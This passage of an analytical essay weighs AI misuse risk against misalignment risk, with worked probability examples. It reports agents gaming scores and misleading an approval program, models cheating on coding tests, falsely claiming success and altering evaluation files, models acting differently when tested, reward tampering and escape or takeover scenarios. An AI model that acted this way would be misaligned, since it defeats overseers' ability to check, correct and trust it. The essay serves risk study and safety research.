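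These defences are hard to complete because so many people have to take part. A single DNA supplier that doesn't check its orders may be enough for a determined attacker, and a hospital that installs a security fix a month late is exposed for that month. The defences will probably prevent much ordinary crime long before they are complete enough to rule out a catastrophe.

### Repairing alignment failures that researchers can measure

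Developers train models to correct bad behaviour, test them to find what remains, and oversee them to catch problems while they are working. Training now looks surprisingly easy to improve for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the work to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For each one, five agents read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small language model. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents shared their results. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests, using the formula

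share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of the shares. Because this multiplies the shares together, a method scored zero overall if it made no improvement on one of the tests, so the agents couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

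The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But they did not eliminate the failures. In two runs on flattery, for example, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, and cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. It still suggests that a shortage of researchers need not delay this kind of work for long.

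In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training.

A monitoring program caught automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they misled the program that approved the plans. None of these attempts became a reported result.

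### Concealed and novel failures

The agents need a score to improve, so they can't work on a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some failures may be too rare to measure or may appear only when a model works for days on one task. A test that takes three days allows far fewer attempts than one that takes half an hour. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks, which is how developers now make models more capable. A company could remove a model's habit of cheating, then reintroduce it by rewarding the model for passing automatic checks.

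A concealed failure is harder still, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards, which makes the score misleading. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) says that some models can already tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. Training such a model until it passes may make it honest or may make it better at recognising tests, and the scores would look the same in both cases. Oversight during use offers a second chance to catch the failure, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that oversight relies on are weakening.

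Combining several kinds of evidence helps less when they share the same flaws. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if all five share a flaw, such as obvious signs that they are tests, and so miss the same models, the chance is still 20%.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research makes this mistake more likely. Agents built from the same model tend to make the same errors, and training that rewards work people approve of leaves the errors people are least likely to notice. This can happen even if the agents aren't plotting anything. Their research could be sound in every detail except the overall judgement that it shows the model is safe, and a company might rely on that judgement to release a dangerous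 system.

Developers also haven't eliminated the known failures. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The methods Chen and colleagues describe might reduce these rates. Lower rates would be good evidence about cheating on programming tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable model would give up power when asked.

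### Warning, the number of people involved, and how long a fix lasts

Most misuse gives defenders warning they can use. A bank notices missing money, and a tester who tries a jailbreak knows within minutes whether it worked. Defenders can learn from many small attacks before a large one. Bioweapons are an exception, since the first successful attack might itself be catastrophic.

Misalignment can also have warning signs, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents in that attack made little effort to look harmless to the company. A capable system that concealed its aims would have the same record of good behaviour as an aligned one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on trial and error as other sciences do, because researchers may discover an error only by releasing a dangerous system.

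Misalignment risk is easier to reduce in one respect, because fewer people have to act. At present a few developers train the most capable models, and a correction made before release reaches every copy. Those developers also want their products to follow instructions. Preventing misuse requires action from the same developers, everyone who publishes a powerful open model, DNA suppliers and the people who maintain hospital computers. This advantage would shrink if many more groups could train such models, because one careless developer might then be enough to cause harm.

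Fixes for misuse tend to become less effective over time because people try to defeat them. Jailbreakers look for new methods, and a safeguard on a hosted model loses much of its value when an open model matches its capabilities. A software patch lasts longer but fixes only one flaw.

People usually have no reason to undo an alignment fix. A criminal who steals a model wants to remove its refusals, but has no reason to make it disobey him. Such a fix can still fail when the developer trains the model further or builds a more capable one, and a model with aims of its own might try to avoid correction.

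Misuse of hosted models is probably the easiest part of either risk to reduce, because developers can test their safeguards directly and more effort has brought clear improvements. Misuse of open models is much harder to reduce through the model itself, so reducing it depends mainly on other defences. Known alignment failures seem easy to reduce, though not to eliminate. Concealed misalignment in a very capable system may be the hardest to deal with, since people could spend a great deal of money on it without finding out whether it had helped. Rating the tractability of misuse or misalignment with a single figure would hide these differences.

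### Measures that lower both risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. Misuse depends on who has access to the AI, what they want, what other resources they have and who is monitoring them. But laws and institutions will no longer constrain an AI that has escaped human control, is powerful enough to overcome humanity and aims to do so.

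The second half of this argument is true almost by definition, because it assumes a system that nobody can stop. It also covers only what happens after release, but social conditions strongly affect whether a company releases such a system at all. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves say that competition between companies or countries encourages recklessness. Outsiders can also constrain weaker systems, as Hugging Face showed when it defended itself.

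They make an exception for a gradual takeover. A series of AI-related disruptions might leave society too fragile to recover from the next one, or competition might push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back. Social conditions would matter at every stage of both processes. The claim therefore holds only for the final stage of one kind of takeover, and gives little reason to leave misalignment to engineers.

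They also claim that some governance measures lower both risks. They suggest reducing the race between developers, requiring outside experts to assess a system before release, making companies liable for harm, and requiring providers to know who their customers are.

Outside assessment has the strongest case for reducing both risks, because an assessor with full access can test whether a model helps attackers and whether it breaks rules on its own, often with the same equipment. Slowing a race gives researchers time to work on both problems if rivals slow down too. Checks on customers mainly reduce misuse, though they might also stop an escaped AI from renting computers under a false name. Liability should improve everyday safety, but it is a weak deterrent against a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage.

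Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that if we expect a measure to reduce one risk, we have no clear reason to think it will increase the other. That is a reasonable starting point, but each measure still needs checking. They accept that funding more alignment research may involve a tradeoff, because of its effects on misuse, and that publishing model weights may involve one too.

Defences outside AI also reduce both risks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that stronger computer security protects against a misaligned AI as well as a criminal. Such security helps most when the AI has to attack something, and less when people have already put the AI in charge.

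### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should prepare society to withstand harmful uses of AI ("resilience") instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands ("nonproliferation"). Nonproliferation includes export controls, licences for building or distributing powerful models, bans on open weights, and attempts to remove dangerous abilities from models.

They consider restriction very hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. As training costs keep falling, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce it. Restriction also leaves society dependent on a few systems. If thousands of products use one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms once spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside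 researchers would have the access they need to find such flaws, and a single leak could undo the policy. Finally, a model that can't look for software flaws is useless to defenders, while a determined attacker can train his own.

The case for restriction rests mainly on the fact that a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot withdraw one that is already public. Even an imperfect restriction keeps some people from getting the model and delays others, and the delay is most useful where defences are slow to build. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that publication also gives the model to operators who may be less careful about keeping it aligned. They accept, however, that open models help independent safety researchers and that restricted access can concentrate power.

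Events since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 have weakened parts of their argument. They expected that agents trained by RL to pursue a single score in open-ended settings would be more ineffective than dangerous. They also thought organisations would catch badly behaved systems in low-stakes trials before trusting them with anything important. The July 2026 attack did come to light during a test, as they would have predicted, but the test harmed another company. Their point that information about bioweapons is already online is also weaker now that novices using language models have answered biological questions far more accurately than novices with only the internet.

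Their practical advice holds up better, partly because they allowed for being wrong. Most of the policies they recommend, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who adopt AI, would be useful whatever AI becomes. They admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. A change of course could reverse every part of that policy except the release of weights already published.

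Restriction and resilience can also work together. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, the defenders gained several months and used them to find flaws in important software. The delay would have achieved much less if nobody had been ready to repair those flaws. In biology, months are too short to develop and distribute most defences, so the case for keeping the most dangerous abilities out of open models for longer is stronger, even though the restriction will eventually fail.

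## Putting both risks on one scale

Even a good mix of restriction and resilience will leave some of each risk, and the choice between paradigms depends on the total that remains. For any paradigm, let a be the residual probability of a misalignment catastrophe and m the residual probability of a misuse catastrophe. Both must cover the same period and use the same definition of catastrophe.

Suppose first that the two risks are independent, so that neither catastrophe makes the other more or less likely. As in the formula for many would-be attackers, the chance of at least one is 1 minus the chance of escaping both:

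1 − (1 − a)(1 − m)

This equals a + m − am. Adding the two risks counts cases with both catastrophes twice, and subtracting am corrects for that. The correction is tiny when both risks are small.

### A worked example and its break-even points

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Paradigm | a | m | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alternative to language models | 20% | 3% | 22.4% |
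| Language models, if agents mostly follow their written goals | 5% | 12% | 16.4% |
| Language models, if heavy RL has weakened that link | 15% | 12% | 25.2% |

If agents mostly follow their written goals, language models lower misalignment risk by 15 percentage points and raise misuse risk by 9, so they are safer overall even though their misuse risk is four times the alternative's. If RL has made agents follow their written goals less closely, language models lower misalignment risk by only 5 points and still raise misuse risk by 9, so they are less safe overall.

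To find how much misuse would cancel the advantage, set the two paradigms' chances of escaping both catastrophes equal. The alternative's chance is 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.776, so

(1 − a)(1 − m) = 0.776

m = 1 − 0.776 ÷ (1 − a)

The break-even value of m is about 18.3% when a is 5% and about 8.7% when a is 15%. The 12% in the table lies between these values, which is why the ranking changes. Fixing m at 12% and solving for a gives a break-even misalignment risk of about 11.8%.

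Someone unsure whether a is 5% or 15% can average the two, weighting each by how likely it seems. If they seem equally likely, a is 10%, the total is 20.8%, and language models are slightly safer than the alternative. Language models are more dangerous only if 15% has more than about a 68% chance of being right.

The same method works with figures that somebody has argued for. In their more modest example, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut Carlsmith's 10% misalignment risk to 1.9% for language models. If the alternative has a 10% misalignment risk and the same invented 3% misuse risk as before, language models are safer until their own misuse risk reaches about 11%. But the 1.9% figure assumes that agents follow their written goals. If there is an even chance that they don't, and the misalignment risk in that case stays at 10%, the average misalignment risk is about 6% and the break-even misuse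 risk falls to about 7%. Doubt about this one assumption therefore nearly halves the extra misuse risk that language models could have while remaining safer than the alternative.

### When one catastrophe is worse than the other

So far a takeover by AI and a misuse catastrophe have counted as equally bad. Let s be the cost of a misuse catastrophe as a fraction of the cost of a takeover. If we ignore the small overlap, the expected cost of a paradigm is

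a + s × m

If a misuse catastrophe is a quarter as bad as a takeover (s = 0.25), the expected harm from language models with a at 15% is 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.18, and the alternative's is 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.2075. Language models are now the better choice, even though they are more likely to lead to a catastrophe of some kind. They remain better while s is below about 0.56, which is the 5 points of misalignment risk they remove divided by the 9 points of misuse risk they add.

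The best reason for such a discount is that people can recover from some catastrophes. Suppose an engineered pandemic killed two billion people, a quarter of everyone alive. The survivors could probably rebuild. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports Ord's calculation that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths. On the same basis, a 1% chance of the pandemic amounts to 20 million, so counting only deaths, it is a quarter as bad. But Ord's figure leaves out future generations. For anyone who cares about them too, the pandemic is much less than a quarter as bad as extinction, provided that civilisation recovers.

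An AI takeover would be harder to reverse, because an AI able to overpower humanity could probably also stop people from regaining control.

The discount is much harder to defend if the misuse ends in a permanent dictatorship. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate risks. The worst result he considers from misuse by large actors is a global totalitarian state. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, lost a war or ran out of people willing to obey him. Statically aligned AI soldiers and officials would not desert him, and they would keep pursuing his goals after his death. A worldwide dictatorship would also have no foreign enemy to defeat it.

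The right value of s therefore depends on how common each kind of misuse catastrophe is. Suppose, with more invented numbers, that a recoverable attack is a tenth as bad as a takeover and a permanent dictatorship is nine tenths as bad. The value of one quarter used above is then right if about one in five misuse catastrophes is a permanent dictatorship. If more than 57% are, s exceeds 0.56 and the alternative becomes the better choice again.

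The mixture could also differ between paradigms. If the alternative is too hard for anyone but governments and large companies to misuse, seizures of power may make up more of its 3%. Using one value of s for both paradigms would then make the alternative look better than it is.

An analyst can easily apply a discount like this twice. If m includes only catastrophes from which humanity can never recover, it already excludes most pandemics and cyberattacks, so it should be well below 12%. The remaining events are about as bad as a takeover, so multiplying m by a quarter as well would understate the risk from misuse.

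### Shared causes and double counting

Some causes would raise both risks. Ord worries that a race between the largest technology companies will push AI laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop if a system looks too dangerous. A company in a hurry is likely to neglect both alignment and protection against misuse.

Suppose there is an even chance of a reckless race. If it happens, language models have a misalignment risk of 28% and a misuse risk of 22%, and otherwise both risks are 2%. The averages are still 15% and 12%. But the total risk, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe, is 43.8% with a race and 4.0% without one, which averages to 23.9% instead of 25.2%. The total falls because the two catastrophes are now more likely to occur together. If a race changed the alternative's risks in the same proportions, its total would fall from 22.4% to about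 22.0%, and the alternative would still be safer.

Stronger links between the two risks could change the ranking. If a is 15% and m is 12%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27% if the two never occur together, but only 15% if misuse catastrophes occur only when a takeover also occurs. For the alternative, the chance ranges only from 20% to 23%.

Both risks could also come from AI that does much of the work of improving AI. Wiblin describes Ord's worry that a misaligned model helping to design its successor could pass on its own aims, so one bad model might corrupt all the models after it. Rapid self-improvement could also put the first company to achieve it the equivalent of many years of progress ahead of its rivals, giving its leaders an unusual opportunity to seize power. Ord thinks explosive self-improvement probably won't happen, but he considers it credible.

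One danger can also increase another without being a catastrophe itself. The encyclopedia entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change raising international tensions and so triggering an AI race. Similarly, AI-assisted cyberattacks might persuade governments to hand their defences over to poorly tested AI systems. The attacks might never count towards m, but they would raise a. Estimating m and a separately and then combining them would miss this effect unless the estimate of a already allowed for the attacks.

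Double counting is a separate problem. Like the reckless investor's bank run, some catastrophes could be classified either way, for example if a terrorist's AI agent seized far more power than he wanted. If 3 of the 12 percentage points of misuse risk come from events like this, and the 15% misalignment risk already includes them, m should be 9%. The total for language models then falls from 25.2% to about 22.7%. A disagreement about definitions could therefore remove nearly all of the difference between the two paradigms.

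### Dates and forgone benefits

The length of the period matters because misuse risk may continue after most misalignment risk has passed. Suppose the figures in the table cover ten years, and most misalignment risk comes from a single transition, when AI first becomes able to overpower people. If that transition goes well, the misalignment risk is mostly over, but attackers can keep trying as long as they have access.

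If the misuse risk stays at 12% in each of three decades, the risk over thirty years is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%. The alternative's 3% per decade becomes about 9%. Even if agents mostly follow their written goals, language models have a total risk of about 35% over that period, compared with 27% for the alternative. This assumes that defences never improve and that later systems bring no new misalignment risk, and both assumptions are doubtful. Still, someone comparing paradigms over a decade could reach the opposite conclusion from someone comparing them over a lifetime.

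When powerful AI arrives affects both risks. Wiblin reports that Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a century. Amodei thinks AI better than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields could arrive within one or two years of his January 2026 essay. A paradigm that took ten years longer to produce such AI would leave more time for alignment research and better defences against attackers. But the delay would offer much less protection if other people built language models in the meantime.

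In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin pointed out that the high running costs Ord expected would be reassuring about takeovers, because there might not be enough computing power in the world to run as many copies as a rebellion would need. Researchers could also study the most capable systems for several years before they became cheap to run. Neither benefit would apply to a paradigm that was expensive to train but cheap to run, because developers could run millions of copies as soon as training finished.

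A safer paradigm may also be less useful. Amodei expects powerful AI to bring enormous advances in biology and economic development, and a slower or weaker system would delay them. It might also do less to protect people from other dangers, such as natural pandemics. The Generalist, an interview podcast, gives Ord's overall estimate of a civilisation-ending catastrophe this century as roughly one in six. If his estimate for unaligned AI is one in ten and the risks are independent, the other risks total about 7%. On these figures, an AI that eliminated every other existential risk could offset only about 7 percentage points of extra risk from AI. Its benefits to health and prosperity would add to that offset, but they are hard to express in the same units.

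The formula also leaves out the option of developing neither paradigm to superintelligence. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would end only if society decided there was a compelling case for resuming development. He accepts that this could backfire if computing power accumulated in the meantime and many groups were ready to race once the moratorium ended. Such a moratorium would need its own values of a and m.

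### How far to trust the numbers

Estimates of m rest on somewhat better evidence than estimates of a. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that analysts can at least look for a trend in deaths from terrorism, whereas AI has caused far too few deaths for that. A trend drawn from those few deaths would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe present AI rather than the systems people fear. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control at the end of 2025, but this does not settle the value of a for later decades. Past terrorist attacks are also a poor guide to one that could end civilisation, since none has come close.

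The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. This is a good reason not to tell a minister that language models carry a 16.4% risk. Break-even values require less precision, because the minister only has to judge whether a risk is above or below some level. But they are only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate them. If the alternative's misalignment risk were 10% instead of 20%, language models with a 5% misalignment risk would break even at about 8% misuse risk, not 18%.

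Choosing among many uncertain estimates also introduces a bias. If somebody estimates the risk of five paradigms and picks the lowest, they will often pick one whose risk they happened to underestimate. The bias is worst for paradigms that nobody has built, since errors in estimating their risk can be very large. An untried alternative should therefore look clearly safer than language models before anyone relies on the comparison.

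### What Ord's estimates measure

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* has one of the few sets of estimates covering both AI and pandemics. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from pandemics. His estimates for nuclear war and climate change were 1 in 1,000 each.

Using 1 in 10 for a and 1 in 30 for m would give a total of 13%, but neither figure is specific to one paradigm. Ord wrote the book when game-trained agents led the field, and his estimate for AI covers any kind that people might build within a century. To isolate the effect of language models, he would have needed separate estimates for a world that builds on them and a world that builds something else.

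The pandemic figure fits m even less well. It includes attacks by people who would never use AI, as well as accidents. Ord was especially worried about well-meaning scientists who make pathogens more dangerous in laboratories that sometimes leak. The figure also leaves out catastrophic misuse unrelated to disease, such as an AI-enabled coup.

Ord also leaves unclear what he counts as unaligned AI. MichaelA notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that the book mostly discusses AI that seizes control for itself. But Ord also mentions people who build AI to win wars or maximise profits, and he describes deliberate misuse as a further threat. If the 1 in 10 already includes misuse, adding AI-assisted pandemics from the other figure counts them twice. If it doesn't, the total risk from AI is higher than 1 in 10, perhaps much higher. Some of that additional risk may fall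 under Ord's 1 in 50 estimate for "other" human-caused dangers, which include dystopias.

Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from unaligned AI would then lie between about 3% and 30%, and the risk from pandemics between about 1% and 10%. AI could therefore be anywhere from a third as dangerous as pandemics to 27 times as dangerous. MichaelA thought even this range might be too narrow. He also mentioned an informal survey from 2008 that was somewhat more pessimistic overall but gave broadly similar figures for AI and engineered pandemics. He cautioned that such estimates may agree only because people have influenced one another.

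### How Ord and Amodei judge the balance

When Ord revisited his estimates in 2024, he said none of them had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For both AI and pandemics, he saw many changes but no clear direction. Within AI, he judged the move to language models mixed, the racing bad and the improvement in governance good. He also said that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities from future systems. His verdict therefore doesn't support the claim that language models have made the world safer overall, or the claim that they have made it more dangerous.

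Ord was no more certain in 2025. When 80,000 Hours asked whether his 1 in 10 had gone up or down, he answered, "I'm not sure." He called it a gift that language models imitated people and were not agents by default, since nobody had chosen them for their safety. But later in the interview he said that his 2024 talk had come at the high point of these changes and that some had since reversed, with both RL and agents returning. He and Wiblin discussed several cases in which RL-trained models had cheated, including one in which a model apparently altered the files used to measure its results. In the table's terms, *a* had probably fallen when language models replaced game-playing systems and then risen again by an unknown amount.

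Amodei doesn't rank the two risks by probability. He thinks misalignment is a real risk, but rejects the claim that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. One reason is that language models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text, which makes them less likely to pursue a single goal above all else. But those inherited motives could also cause failures that a game-trained agent would not have. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme, such as deciding that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. He believes the odds of overcoming all the risks are good if people act decisively. He runs a company that sells language models, so his optimism warrants some caution, though he has described the dangers more fully than most people in his position.

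In an interview recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord put more emphasis on one advantage of current systems, that they reason in text people can read. Wiblin reports that Ord considers this extraordinarily lucky. Ord thinks that research which made AI's reasoning unreadable in exchange for a meaningful gain in ability could be among the most harmful ever done. Losing readable reasoning would probably raise a without reducing m, since an attacker has little need to read an agent's reasoning as long as it does what he wants. Ord sees some reluctance among laboratories to give up readable reasoning and hopes it will become a moral norm, like most scientists' unwillingness to clone a human being.

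## Language models compared with four alternatives

Ord and Amodei were mostly judging language models. A choice between paradigms also depends on how dangerous another kind of AI would be if it could do the same work. The same questions apply to each alternative: how it might become misaligned, how easily a malicious person could direct it, how widely it would spread, and which safeguards would work.

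### Why the systems must be equally capable

Comparing a leading language model with something as limited as a Go program mixes up the effect of the paradigm with the effect of capability. To separate them, let L be the risk from a highly capable language model, A₀ the risk from an alternative as it exists today, and A₁ the risk from that alternative once it can do the same work as the language model. Then

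L − A₀ = (L − A₁) + (A₁ − A₀)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 6% for the language model (L), 1% for the existing alternative (A₀) and 9% for an equally capable version of the alternative (A₁). The language model is 5 percentage points riskier than the existing alternative. But matching the language model's capability would add 8 points to the alternative's risk, so the language model would then be 3 points safer.

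Two systems are equally capable if they can do the same range of jobs about equally well, including the dangerous ones. This definition is hard to apply to a system that doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as depending on an AI's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, meaning the actions open to it. The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A fair comparison with a predictor that doesn't act keeps intelligence equal and lets goal pursuit and affordances differ, but it must also include any people or software that act on the predictor's answers.

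The condition applies to language models too. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that today's language models seem fairly nice because they get most of their skill by imitating people. He doubts that a language model will ever become an AGI. If one did, he expects it would get there through continuous learning and much more RL, which would remove the reasons for its good behaviour.

He illustrates the role of imitation with made-up probabilities that a model produces a correct proof of a difficult mathematical result. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after RL on automatically checked answers. Pre-training doubles the chance about 156 times and the later stages double it about 8 more times, so pre-training supplies about 95% of the doublings, slightly less than the 99% that Byrnes credits to imitation.

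But the last 8 doublings turn a model that is nearly always wrong into one that people would pay to use, and they may strongly affect what it tries to do. The number of doublings is better evidence of where a model's skill comes from than of where its aims come from. A fair comparison therefore uses a language model with all the RL it needs to do the job, rather than a chatbot from 2024.

### Agents trained in games and simulations

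AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without using human games. A general agent trained this way would practise in simulated worlds with tools, money and rivals instead of a board, and would earn rewards for completing many different tasks.

One argument for building AI this way is that the agent would not pick up human vices from human writing. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI with superhuman abilities could be seriously dangerous even with only ordinary human moral flaws or an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation. Developers would also decide what the simulated world contained, so if they left out biology, the agent would have no way to learn it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that training in human-like environments could produce skills for limited tasks without human-like goals, though he added that it would bring its own risks.

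The main objection is that these advantages shrink as the agent becomes more capable. An agent that can run a company has to understand language, law and people. It would learn about people because that helped it win, and nothing in its training would make it care about them. Ord notes that the game-playing systems learned to push towards victory however an opponent tried to stop them. Anyone trying to switch off a general agent of this kind would be in much the same position as that opponent.

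Misspecified rewards would also cause more trouble. Byrnes mentions a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. A more capable agent might seize control of the mechanism that calculates its reward and then stop people from interfering with it. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this would be the best way to maximise reward, if the agent were able to do it.

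That result concerns an agent that tries to maximise reward, which a trained agent may not do. Drexler argued that RL systems do not seek rewards: the reward is a signal that adjusts the agent during training, and the finished agent may not seek it. This weakens the theoretical result but is only partly reassuring, since the Tetris program defeated its designers' purpose whether or not it sought the reward.

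People might also have little time to study such an agent while it was about as capable as they are. Ord recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would pass through the human range very quickly, because there is nothing special about human ability. Human ability does matter for language models because they learn from human writing, but there is no such reason for game-trained agents to slow down at that level. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes observes that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that took very little more.

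A malicious novice could not redirect a game-trained agent just by typing a request, as he could with a language model. A developer could strengthen this protection by offering customers only a fixed menu of goals. But customers would want to give orders in their own words, and the easiest way to allow that would be to add a language model. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, predicts in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* that if general agents of this kind arrive, language models will probably be one of their components.

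How widely these agents would spread depends mostly on what a general agent would cost to train, which nobody knows. Their weights would be as easy to copy as any other model's. Safeguards that screen conversations would not work on an agent that did not use language, and investigators would have no written plans to examine afterwards.

Researchers have measured superhuman play and badly specified rewards in games, but nobody has shown that an agent trained only on games can do the range of work that language models do. Greenblatt says the approach was not very useful for the tasks people cared about and that language models dramatically outcompeted it. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents that use language can also pursue a score at other people's expense. People still disagree about whether game-trained agents would do so more often at equal capability.

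### Brain-like systems that keep learning

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from systems that learn the way a brain does, but he hopes the researchers trying to build such systems will keep failing until someone has a much better plan for making them safe.

He thinks the human brain proves that a far better learning algorithm is possible. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that humans invented farming, science and rocket ships with a single brain design, simple enough for the genome to specify, although evolution had not prepared them for any of these. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours without being redesigned. Children who grow up without a grammatical language have invented one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language, but a language model trained on text without grammar would not invent a grammatical language.

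The system Byrnes has in mind would build a model of the world and use it to generate plans. A part called the critic would estimate how good each plan was, and the system would carry out the ones that scored well. Programmers would write a reward function to play the role of hunger, pain and other innate drives, and its signals would keep correcting the critic. The system would also keep changing its weights as long as it ran.

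Pre-training makes a language model imitate the text it observes. If polite replies follow complaints in the training text, the model tends to answer complaints politely. Byrnes thinks brains do not work like this. He imagines somebody with no social instincts who sees a man queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but will join the queue only if he already wants some. A brain-like AI could likewise learn everything about how kind people behave without wanting to be kind, and then act kindly for as long as that was useful.

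Programmers would therefore have to build kindness into the reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows how. They could train a program to recognise behaviour that people approve of and use its output as the reward. He objects that an AI that does nothing bad would earn the same reward as one that never gets caught, and he expects the system to learn not to get caught.

Even a well-chosen reward function might correct the critic too late. The critic evaluates a plan before the system acts, but the reward function corrects the critic only afterwards. If the system has already sent a copy of itself elsewhere or rewritten its reward function, the correction no longer helps.

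Continual learning would make the system harder to supervise. Suppose it has spent six months planning a new company. A weaker AI that checks one decision in a thousand would not know the reasons for that decision, and to find out, it would have to learn much of what the system had learned. Tests before release would also be less informative, because the system could later learn to do something it had failed to do in the test.

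Byrnes sees one advantage in brain-like AI, which is that programmers would choose its innate drives directly. He believes the human genome creates compassion and respect for social norms through the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. If researchers could find and adapt those lines, a brain-like AI might have more dependable motives than a language model that picked up its character from the internet. Byrnes is working on this problem but has not solved it.

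### Tens of thousands of possible developers

Training a leading language model takes an enormous amount of computation, which limits the number of developers. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system of human ability would need only about one gaming graphics chip, even to train from scratch, and he thinks this training might take a couple of weeks. He thinks tens of thousands of groups and individuals worldwide would eventually be able to train a superintelligence. Once a brain-like system was doing anything impressive, he expects that turning it into a superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research.

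If Byrnes is right, proliferation would be much worse than with language models. Governments could not control the technology by monitoring large data centres, and withholding the weights would achieve little because other groups could train their own. The main remaining protection would be to keep the algorithm secret, which would be difficult because the research he worries about consists of people experimenting with small models and publishing the results.

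Having so many developers would increase misalignment risk as well as misuse risk. Suppose 20,000 groups each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating a system that escaped control. If the groups were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. For five independent companies that each had a 1 in 100 chance, it would be about 5%.

Successful misuse of brain-like AI might be rare at first. A criminal who cannot align the AI cannot make it serve him, so he would be more likely to lose control of it than to carry out his plan. Bengio and colleagues note that some people want AI to replace humanity, and such people might not mind losing control.

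Once somebody published a reliable way to set the system's drives, anyone with a gaming computer could train an AI to pursue whatever goals they chose. Solving alignment could then increase misuse more than it would with language models, where most attackers have to use a model that somebody else trained.

Byrnes offers few safeguards. He thinks a group that was far ahead and kept its methods secret could slow down to run tests, but that this would gain months at best. He tentatively favours a "pivotal act", which means using a powerful AI to stop others from building a dangerous one. This would give one group or one AI the kind of power that Davidson and colleagues, who studied AI-enabled coups, want nobody to have.

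### How much depends on the hardware estimate

The fear of extreme proliferation depends on an estimate that Byrnes does not defend in these posts. He says it comes largely from his opinions about what the brain computes. The brain shows that a small, efficient system can be intelligent, but not that a programmer could train an equivalent in two weeks, since a child needs years of experience and starts with drives that evolution shaped.

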